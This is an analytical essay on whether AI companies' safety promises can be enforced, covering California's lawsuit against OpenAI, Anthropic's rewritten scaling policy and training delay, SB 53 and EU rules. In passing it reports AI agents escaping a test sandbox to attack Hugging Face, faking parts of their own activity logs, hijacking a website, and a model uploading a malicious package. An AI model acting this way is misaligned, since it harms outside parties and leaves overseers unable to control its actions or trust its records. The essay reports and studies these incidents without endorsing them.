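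The complaint's most striking allegation is that OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state has reported this correctly, OpenAI will find the figure hard to dispute because it provided it. The figure is also hard to interpret because the public has no list of the incidents. A loss of control could mean an incident like the Hugging Face one, or an agent opening a web page it should not have.

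The reason there is no list is in dispute. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of every incident it knows about. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Companies under investigation often resist broad demands, sometimes for good reasons such as protecting security details, and a judge may find some of the state's requests excessive.

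California's attorney general is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and to give up profits from those he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Unless the court counts a great many violations, those penalties would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, and the order to change its practices would matter far more.

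OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that since July the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, told the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a system for disclosing similar behaviour. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that four outside assessors would work inside the company.

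The first part of this reply has some merit, since Anthropic's and Meta's models caused similar incidents. But it doesn't answer the charge of deception, because other companies' accidents have no bearing on whether OpenAI described its own safeguards truthfully. Pusateri also said that OpenAI had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office and would continue to, but Bonta's complaint describes the same dealings as stonewalling. OpenAI's description of its talks with this office, in 2025 or 2026, gives a rather incomplete idea of how they went.

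### What the agreement changed

It helps to set the terms beside both the plan that OpenAI abandoned and its later conduct.

| Matter | OpenAI's plan, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 | Known by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the company's directors | Nonprofit has only a minority shareholder's vote | Nonprofit alone appoints them | Nine of 11 nonprofit directors sit on both boards |
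| Safety decisions | Directors may balance safety against returns | Directors consider only the mission; a nonprofit committee can halt releases | Two formal delays at unknown dates; no known staff for the committee |
| Nonprofit-only directors | No requirement | Two within a year | Kolter and Christiano |
| State oversight | Almost none of the business | Regular meetings and 21 days' notice of major changes | State alleges that OpenAI withheld information |
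| Nonprofit's stake | About $30 billion, by press reports | 26%, worth about $130 billion | Worth close to $200 billion; at least $1 billion of spending planned in a year |

Formally, the attorneys general got a lot. Every entry in the third column improves on the second, and most have held for a year. That isn't long, but Facebook allegedly broke its first privacy order sooner. Changes in practice are harder to find. The clearest is Christiano's seat, followed by the survival of a committee that had been delaying model releases. There is no public sign that the agreement changed how OpenAI tested its models before July 2026.

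It is also unclear whether the nonprofit gained financially overall. Not For Private Gain estimates that the reported $30 billion would have been between 9% and 19% of the company, so the nonprofit's share rose. In exchange, it lost its claim to all profits above the cap, and OpenAI has not published enough about the cap for outsiders to tell whether the larger share is worth more than the lost claim.

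#### What would have happened without it

If the two states had done nothing, OpenAI would probably have carried out something like the December plan. Kolter's committee would have had no guaranteed place, and the nonprofit would have been a rich charity with no say over models. The attorneys general would also have lost most of their authority over the business, because that authority depends on the nonprofit's control of it.

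The attack on Hugging Face and much of the response to it would probably have happened without the agreement. Fifteen states that were not parties to the agreement pressed OpenAI over the attack, and in October the Federal Trade Commission sent the company legal demands for documents. California's lawsuit rests on its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to businesses whether or not they have signed an agreement with the state, so Bonta could have sued over the same events without the memorandum.

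The memorandum also seems to have given him less information than he might have hoped. It entitles his office to quarterly meetings and timely information about OpenAI's operations, yet he needed subpoenas to ask about the incidents and says he still hasn't had proper answers. The meetings may have helped him know what to ask for, but their content is private.

The states might also have refused the restructuring and gone to court to keep the old structure, under which the nonprofit ran the business and investors' profits were capped. Not For Private Gain compares the agreement with that structure when it calls the restructuring a major loss for the public, though it considers the final terms much better than the December plan. The states might have lost such a case, or won it and left OpenAI short of money to compete with rivals that have no nonprofit to answer to. Jennings and Bonta got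 their concessions by permitting most of what OpenAI wanted, so the agreement records both what the company gave up and what it was allowed to do.

The terms will matter again if OpenAI sells shares to the public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. New investors may well want the nonprofit's special rights reduced. The December plan would have given the nonprofit no such rights. Now its board would have to consent to any reduction, and Bonta's office would have 21 days to object before the board consented.

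## Do AI companies keep promises that nobody forced on them?

OpenAI's agreement was a forced promise with mixed results. That counts against forced promises only if unforced ones do better. They seemed to at US factories, where Short and Toffel found clear improvement only among plants that had pledged to police themselves without an explicit threat. AI companies have made many promises with no lawsuit or order behind them. Researchers have scored one large set of these, and Anthropic has publicly rewritten its best-known promise.

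### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies agreed to eight commitments that the White House had asked for. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models before release to find dangerous behaviour, share information about risks, label AI-made sound and images, and protect their model weights. Anyone who steals the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it without the company's safeguards. The White House set no penalties and appointed nobody to check whether the companies complied.

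*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point for each indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

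The average was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple bottom with 13%.

| Signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 69% |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple | 13% |

Apple's score is a little unfair because it had only about five months to act before the cut-off, while the first two groups had more than 15. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group did better because the commitments already fitted its companies' business. If so, part of that group's score is for things those companies would have done anyway.

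All 16 companies published what their models could do, which helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shared non-public information about risks with the government. Protecting model weights went worst, with an average of 17% and no points at all for 11 companies. (The paper's detailed table gives Palantir full marks here and its summary gives it none. Full marks would raise the average to 23%.)

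#### What public evidence misses

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no published evidence. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a company that protects its model weights well has good reason not to describe how. The 17% is therefore a poor estimate of how secure the weights are, and is probably too low.

Other features of the scoring also raise the companies' scores. Half of the companies received the points for labelling generated sound and images because they made no models that produce either. Companies averaged 92% on that commitment, and leaving it out would lower the overall average to about 47%. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

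A company also controls its own score, because it writes the documents being scored. A company whose practice doesn't match its policies could score as well as one that follows them.

#### How free were these promises?

The commitments were more voluntary than a settlement, but regulation was looming when the companies signed them. They were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force, and the White House announced them with a promise to "take decisive action". President Biden then issued an executive order on AI, which a later administration rescinded. The study is therefore a poor test of pure goodwill. It shows that under a mild threat of law that later faded, companies did about half of what they had promised, as far as outsiders could see.

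### Pledges to pause

Some developers went further than the White House had asked, promising in their safety frameworks to hold back any model that reached a danger threshold before its safeguards were ready. Keeping that promise could put a company at a serious disadvantage, because its rivals could carry on.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They used evidence up to 3 June, including companies' answers to a questionnaire that filled some of the gaps in public documents. Anthropic earned the highest overall grade, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

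The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Over the same period, as compliance deadlines in the US and Europe approached, these companies published longer frameworks. The law seems to have led them to write these documents, even as they weakened or dropped the most demanding promise in them.

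The institute is not neutral. In 2023 it published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest experiments, so it was likely to mark a company down for abandoning a pause. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded the advocacy group Encode, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The grades are best treated as informed opinion. It is easier to check whether a company has removed a promise, and easiest with Anthropic, because it publishes every version of its policy.

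### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of the changes since then, and some early ones loosened the policy slightly. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It lengthened the testing interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, when it first switched on its third level of protection, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a reason for each change and left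 the promise to pause in place both times.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do itself from what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. The company writes of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

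What remains of the pause depends on rivals:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clearly leads | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| Every rival with such a model can show strong safety measures | To delay until its own are at least as good |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

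For now, "highly capable" means able to produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. The table leaves out the case in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, which is also when a pause would be hardest to keep.

Anthropic also now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments" but public goals to grade itself against. It requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. By April, Anthropic had met two of its roadmap goals, one of which required it only to launch some ambitious security research projects, not to finish them.

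#### Karnofsky's explanation

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting at Anthropic, had helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, develop the idea of such policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views, Karnofsky (2026) says a voluntary pause was never a main aim. He wanted companies to have targets they would be embarrassed to miss, and legislators to have tested practices to turn into law.

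Karnofsky thinks the first aim partly worked. Anthropic had promised strong defences against "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to help with things like biological weapons. Building these defences took work from many departments with other priorities, and he believes the company would not have managed it without the policy. A critic replied under the post that a determined person could still break through in roughly ten hours, which would make the defences a minor obstacle. Even so, Anthropic seems to have put real effort into a promise that nobody had forced it to make.

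Readers generally understood the next levels to require protection against government-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that within about two years except by stopping, or by slowing down so much that it amounted to stopping.

The thresholds were also less clear than he had expected. Anthropic switched on its third level of protection because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that stopped inside this "grey zone" would mostly look alarmist.

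Karnofsky's most interesting argument is that if declaring a model has crossed a line would halt the business, everyone involved has a reason to find that it hasn't. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" of this kind, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. The company's record gives him some support. Two weeks before the new version, Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for a new model was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like, though that threshold did not itself require a pause.

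Karnofsky also says that no leading company will pause for long because of such a policy, so little is lost by admitting it. He had pushed for the change since February 2025, so it is hard to attribute to any single event of early 2026. In a footnote, though, he recalls that these policies began when the prospects for tough regulation were roughly at their peak. By 2026 those prospects had shrunk. Karnofsky denies that this prompted the rewrite, which he attributes mainly to design flaws. The timing still fits research on voluntary programmes, which work best while compulsory rules remain a credible alternative.

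#### The critics' reply

Many of the replies came from people who had taken the commitment to pause seriously. One said that Anthropic employees had described the policy on more than a dozen occasions as binding the company to the mast. Another, replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said the change broke a meaningful promise on which people had based career decisions. A third objection was that a company has not committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment at any time.

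Karnofsky answered that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what, and that his own earlier writing had included escape clauses in case rivals did not follow. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of a binding promise. One reader pointed out that Karnofsky, through his marriage, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stood to make fortunes when the company listed its shares. This financial interest is a reason to check Karnofsky's arguments carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong.

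Other critics had never believed the promise. Before the rewrite, a writer in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* did not expect a pause in practice and said the policy did not strictly require one. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique published after the change, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, as saying he would have felt "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed the promise.

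Both sides have a point, but the critics' point matters more to outsiders. The policy did allow for revision, and a company that openly withdraws a promise and gives its reasons behaves better than one that keeps the promise on paper and ignores it. But for more than two years Anthropic benefited from a promise that many people, including some of its own staff, thought was firmer than it was. People trusted the company more than the promise justified, as happens in legitimacy laundering, though this was not a case of it because nobody had forced Anthropic to make the promise.

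### A delay that no policy required

Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a model anyway. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay was to last at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic acted "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

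At the same time, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment, Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, also reports a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve later ones.

The delay may not have been a free choice, because Amodei's denial covers incidents and Anthropic was under other pressures. Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that calls for a slowdown had grown in recent months as AI models appeared to evade human instructions. One of Anthropic's own models, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to a real public software library. California had sued OpenAI two weeks before the announcement. Anthropic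 had also listed its shares on 19 November, in the largest public offering on record, which made its reputation more valuable than ever.

None of these pressures forced Anthropic to delay. No court or regulator had asked it to, and new shareholders usually want products sooner. In September, Amodei had also called for the industry to slow down, so the delay fits his public position. The pressures may have contributed to the decision, but on this evidence an accusation of laundering would be weak.

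The delay may benefit the public less than its length suggests. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic could lose a good part of any lead it has by waiting. Outsiders can learn something about the company's character from its willingness to take that risk. But Anthropic held back only its own model, so if its rivals carry on as before, they will probably reach dangerous capabilities just as soon.

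Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm that training would otherwise have begun in November. Outsiders will also find it hard to tell in January whether the company has reached its higher standard, unless it publishes the standard and how it met it.

### Why free promises fail too

The White House scores and the pause pledges give little evidence that AI companies keep promises better when nobody forces them. Government inspectors still visited the factories that did well without a threat. AI companies' unforced promises have mostly had no inspector, and they have weakened for much the same reasons as forced ones.

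The most obvious reason is commercial interest. Companies kept the promises that benefited them, such as describing what their models can do. Anthropic kept a harder one when it built its jailbreak defences, but that work did not threaten its business. Its promise to pause did, and the company withdrew it before ever having to pause. Google likewise dropped its weapons pledge once military work had become attractive.

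Competition makes a costly promise harder to keep. Suppose there are five companies, and each one that pauses spends $1 billion to produce $3 billion worth of extra safety, shared equally among the five. A company that pauses alone gets $0.6 billion of safety, so it loses $0.4 billion. If all five pause, each gets $3 billion of safety and is $2 billion better off. Every company would therefore welcome a rule that made all five pause, even though none would pause first.

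Anthropic describes its own situation as a collective action problem of this sort. Karnofsky, surprisingly, does not, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see another's pause only as an opportunity. If Anthropic is right, promises that depend on what rivals do could gradually lead every company to join. If Karnofsky is right, such promises will rarely take effect, and only a law would hold back the companies that want to race.

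The third reason is how the commitments were worded. The White House text asked companies to empower their trust and safety teams and to protect children, without saying what would count as doing so. Wang and colleagues found these phrases so broad that they doubted whether such high-level commitments meant much. The first version also covered only models more powerful than the best available in July 2023, so it didn't apply to products the companies were already selling. The Future of Life Institute made a similar complaint about vague wording in the newer safety frameworks, and told Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their danger thresholds measurable.

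Precise promises can go out of date, a risk the institute's advice doesn't mention. Anthropic's early policy was fairly precise, and the company guessed wrong about which tests and safeguards would make sense two years later. When a promise goes out of date, a company has a respectable reason to rewrite it at the same time as it has a commercial one. Vague promises last longer because nobody can show that the company has broken them.

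## When can a public promise be enforced?

A promise in a blog post is rarely a contract. A contract requires each side to give something, and when a company tells the public it will test its models, the people who might sue it for stopping have given it nothing in return. Google could therefore drop its weapons pledge without breaking any agreement. Anyone who wants a court to enforce such a promise usually needs another legal route.

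| Route | Who can sue | What they must prove | How long it binds | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) consent order | The US government | The company broke a term | Usually 20 years | More than $50,000 per violation |
| Private settlement | The people who settled | The company broke a term | Until the company has done what it agreed | Damages, or punishment for contempt if a court order contains the terms |
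| Conditions agreed with an attorney general | That attorney general | The company broke a term | As written; OpenAI's have no end date | Whatever a judge orders, unless the agreement names a penalty |
| California's unfair competition law | The attorney general, local prosecutors, and people who lost money | A claim was likely to deceive the public | While the company makes the claim | Refunds and a court order; up to $2,500 per violation if an official sues |
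| Section 5 of the FTC Act | The FTC | A claim would mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | While the company makes the claim | Usually an order first; fines mostly for breaking the order |
| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors | A false statement that matters to investors, usually made knowingly or recklessly | While investors rely on the statement | Investors' losses, and fines |
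| California's SB 53 | California's attorney general | The company broke its own safety framework, misled the public or failed to report an incident | Until the state repeals it or federal law overrides it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The company failed in a duty under the Act | Until the EU changes it | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

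### Orders and settlements

A company that signs an order or settlement agrees to specific terms with somebody who can sue, which makes a breach fairly easy to prove. In 2012 the FTC had to allege that Facebook had deceived its users, but afterwards it needed to show only that Facebook had broken the order.

Only the FTC can enforce its order against Facebook, so if the agency is slow or loses interest, users cannot enforce it themselves. Private settlements have the same limit. An author covered by Anthropic's copyright settlement can complain to the judge about a missed payment, but a reader who worries about pirated books cannot.

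A federal court can also lose its power to enforce a settlement when it dismisses the case. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that the court keeps this power only if its order retains it or includes the settlement's terms. Otherwise, the injured side has to start a new lawsuit for breach of contract.

### Laws against misleading statements

Consumer and securities laws can apply to promises a company made to the general public, but they punish false statements, and breaking a promise does not always make it false. Suppose a company says in January that it will test every model for a month before release, and stops doing so in June. If its managers meant what they said in January, the statement was true then, but it becomes misleading if the company leaves it on its website after June. A company can therefore usually avoid liability by announcing that it has changed its mind, as Google and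 Anthropic did.

Legitimacy laundering is almost impossible to prosecute under these laws. A statement such as "we run these tests because we care" describes a motive, and courts tend to treat general talk of values as puffery that no sensible person relies on. California's complaint against OpenAI is instead built on claims that can be checked against the facts, as "we run these tests in an isolated environment" could be.

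California's unfair competition law sets penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which can add up to a large sum because a judge decides what counts as one violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 misleading communications. An AI company that repeated a false safety claim to millions of users could face a similar calculation.

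#### The FTC's demands

On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas an agency can issue before deciding whether to sue. An unnamed person familiar with the demands told Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The same person said the agency planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations later. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and said they concerned possible consumer protection violations.

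The request for marketing materials makes sense because a deception case compares what a company told customers with what it knew. The FTC can also act against unfair practices that are not deceptive, if they cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid.

A demand for documents is not an accusation. Even if the FTC found deception, the likely first result would be a consent order like Facebook's, and large fines would follow only if the company broke it. State laws can bring penalties straight away. Curi reports that on the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

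#### Investors

When a company sells shares to the public, buyers can sue it over an important false statement in the prospectus without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so it now faces this risk for whatever its prospectus says about safety.

For later statements, investors normally have to prove intent or recklessness. They also have to prove that the falsehood caused them to lose money, so they have no case if a safety failure does not affect the share price. Securities law does not protect people harmed by a model unless they own shares.

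### SB 53: a law that makes a company keep its own rules

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, so a company's own policy becomes a legal duty.

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

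A large developer's framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects. They include:

- the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards it will apply;
- how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- its use of outside assessors;
- the security of unreleased model weights;
- the risks of its own internal use of models, including a model getting around oversight.

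Harm counts as "catastrophic" only if the model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outsiders were involved. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Staff who work on these risks can report violations to the attorney general, and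 the company may not punish them for it.

#### Two limits

SB 53 requires a company to follow the promises in its framework only while they remain there. The company may change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The fines are also small. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation before the bill passed. Since a large developer has revenue above $500 million, one fine is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The older unfair competition law could cost a company far more, because its penalties can apply to each misleading communication.

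*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, with companies designing their own practices and government bodies checking their claims. On that view, the small size of the fine matters less than the information gathered. But Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

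### Why the law did not catch the Hugging Face attack

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
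- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack did not kill or injure anyone and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth kind could apply. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the emergency office said the attack "did not meet the threshold".

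Lawyers have found it hard to say whether California's AI law applies to the escape of OpenAI's models from their sandbox. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, are less sure that the exclusion applies, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether models would deceive OpenAI. Writing in July, they were unsure whether the agents had deceived anyone. METR later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception easier to argue.

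Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition, a materially higher catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. An attorney general could answer that the law lists escaping control and attacking a company without supervision among the routes to catastrophe. Still, the official reading is reasonable, since the actual damage was limited.

Late amendments created part of the gap by narrowing some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting exists to reveal whether an incident was dangerous, so a law should not require proof of danger first. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents in the same words, so they have the same gap.

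Even if SB 53 had required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, the report would not have told the public much. The law requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, and the public has no right to see the report. OpenAI disclosed more than that within days of Hugging Face's announcement. A broader reporting duty would matter most for incidents that no victim announces. Mission Local describes a Reuters report linking OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed that incident, and SB 53 did not cover it either.

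### Verifiers, auditors and the November proposals

SB 53 lets companies describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to use any. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that prepare for outside checks. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, due by 1 January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may carry out covered audits.

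According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Responsible Care's outside auditors also checked systems, with no measurable effect on accidents or emissions. An earlier draft of SB 813 gave more hope of checking results, because it included an "advanced safety standard" requiring "demonstrable outcomes", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). But the draft said that failing to meet a standard would not by itself make a company liable.

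The software industry's trade association opposed both laws because it feared separate rules in California while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported them, which was a small concession because neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

Mandatory checks came up two months later. On 18 November, Newsom's office published recommendations that would go much further, set out in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026):

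- the state, not the companies, would set baseline standards for all AI developers;
- independent organisations would test models throughout training, development and deployment;
- companies would have to report more incidents and have verified plans for shutting their models down;
- the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state could cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

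None of these proposals is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Two of the proposals were also in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down.

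The shutdown power would make a breach a more serious risk, because a company can budget for a $1 million fine much more easily than for losing the use of its best model. AI companies would then be closer to the position of nuclear operators, whose regulator can take a reactor out of service. Congress could still override any state rules with federal law.

### Europe's code of practice

The EU has moved further from self-written rules. Since August 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models in Europe. Those supplying the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft.

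The Act states these duties in general terms. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show the Commission that it meets the duties in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter is more specific than SB 53. It names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Its deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm, and signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The Hugging Face attack might well have qualified as one, although it is less clear how far the Act applies to models that a company is only testing internally.

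The Commission could not fine these companies until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, and restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the SB 53 maximum for one violation. It is too early to know how firmly the Commission will use these powers, because they are only four months old and companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

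### Do enforceable promises make companies promise less?

If the law fines a company for breaking its own rules, the company has a reason to write rules too vague to break. A lawyer reading a draft framework might change "we will not release a model that fails this test" to "we will consider the results of this test". Liability could then leave the public with weaker promises than before.

Nike's case gives some support to the objection that enforcement discourages companies from speaking publicly. In 1998, the activist Marc Kasky sued Nike under California's unfair competition law over its public statements defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. The state's supreme court allowed the case to go ahead in 2002, and Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. Nike held back its corporate responsibility report, citing the lawsuit, and did not publish another until 2005, when it also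 named its suppliers' factories. By then, California's voters had limited such lawsuits to people who had lost money, so Nike may have spoken more freely because it faced less legal risk.

There is less evidence from AI. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy, which then contained the promise to pause, as voluntary. Anthropic removed that promise eight weeks after the law took effect. The timing fits the objection, but Karnofsky began arguing for the change seven months before SB 53 became law, and a fine of $1 million is hardly enough to explain it.

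Separating the compliance framework from the voluntary policy may matter more than the rewrite. If only the framework is binding, a company can put its most ambitious promises in the voluntary policy, where it is free to break them. The attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy is binding too, because the law broadly defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. That argument would give companies a reason to remove ambitious promises from both documents.

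Unclear wording can help a company accused of breaking a public promise. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that OpenAI was calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had not followed them. The wording may really have been unclear. Either way, an attorney general has to prove that the company broke the framework, which is difficult when the framework supports two readings.

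Fear of liability can't be the only reason companies make vague promises, because they also do so when no legal penalty threatens them, as in the White House commitments and Responsible Care's pollution code. A company that promises less because it might have to keep its word also gives the public more accurate information. The public loses something only if the company would have kept the bolder promise, and the record of voluntary promises gives little reason to expect that.

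#### Minimum content

The usual reply to the objection is to have the law specify what a framework must contain, so that a company cannot escape by saying less. SB 53 does this only weakly. It lists subjects to cover but does not say how detailed a framework must be, so a company could arguably cover the subject of outside assessors by writing that it uses them where appropriate. Singer and colleagues count the level of detail among the choices California has to make as it puts the law into effect. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law requires a company to report the results of its risk assessments but sets no minimum for the assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer or less thorough ones.

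Firmer rules already exist for American banks' privacy notices. Since 2009, federal regulators have offered banks a standard form, and a bank that uses it correctly has met its legal duty to explain its practices. The form lists reasons for sharing customers' data, and the bank answers yes or no to each. A bank that uses the form can still share a great deal of data, but it has to be specific about why. Rules for AI companies could similarly require a safety framework to state which test result would stop a release and who would make the decision.

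Prescribing what frameworks must say also has drawbacks. Companies may do only the minimum, and a fixed list of tests can go out of date, as parts of Anthropic's early policy did within two years. A regulator that could revise the list would help. SB 53 gives no agency the power to revise those requirements, though the November proposals would let the state set standards.

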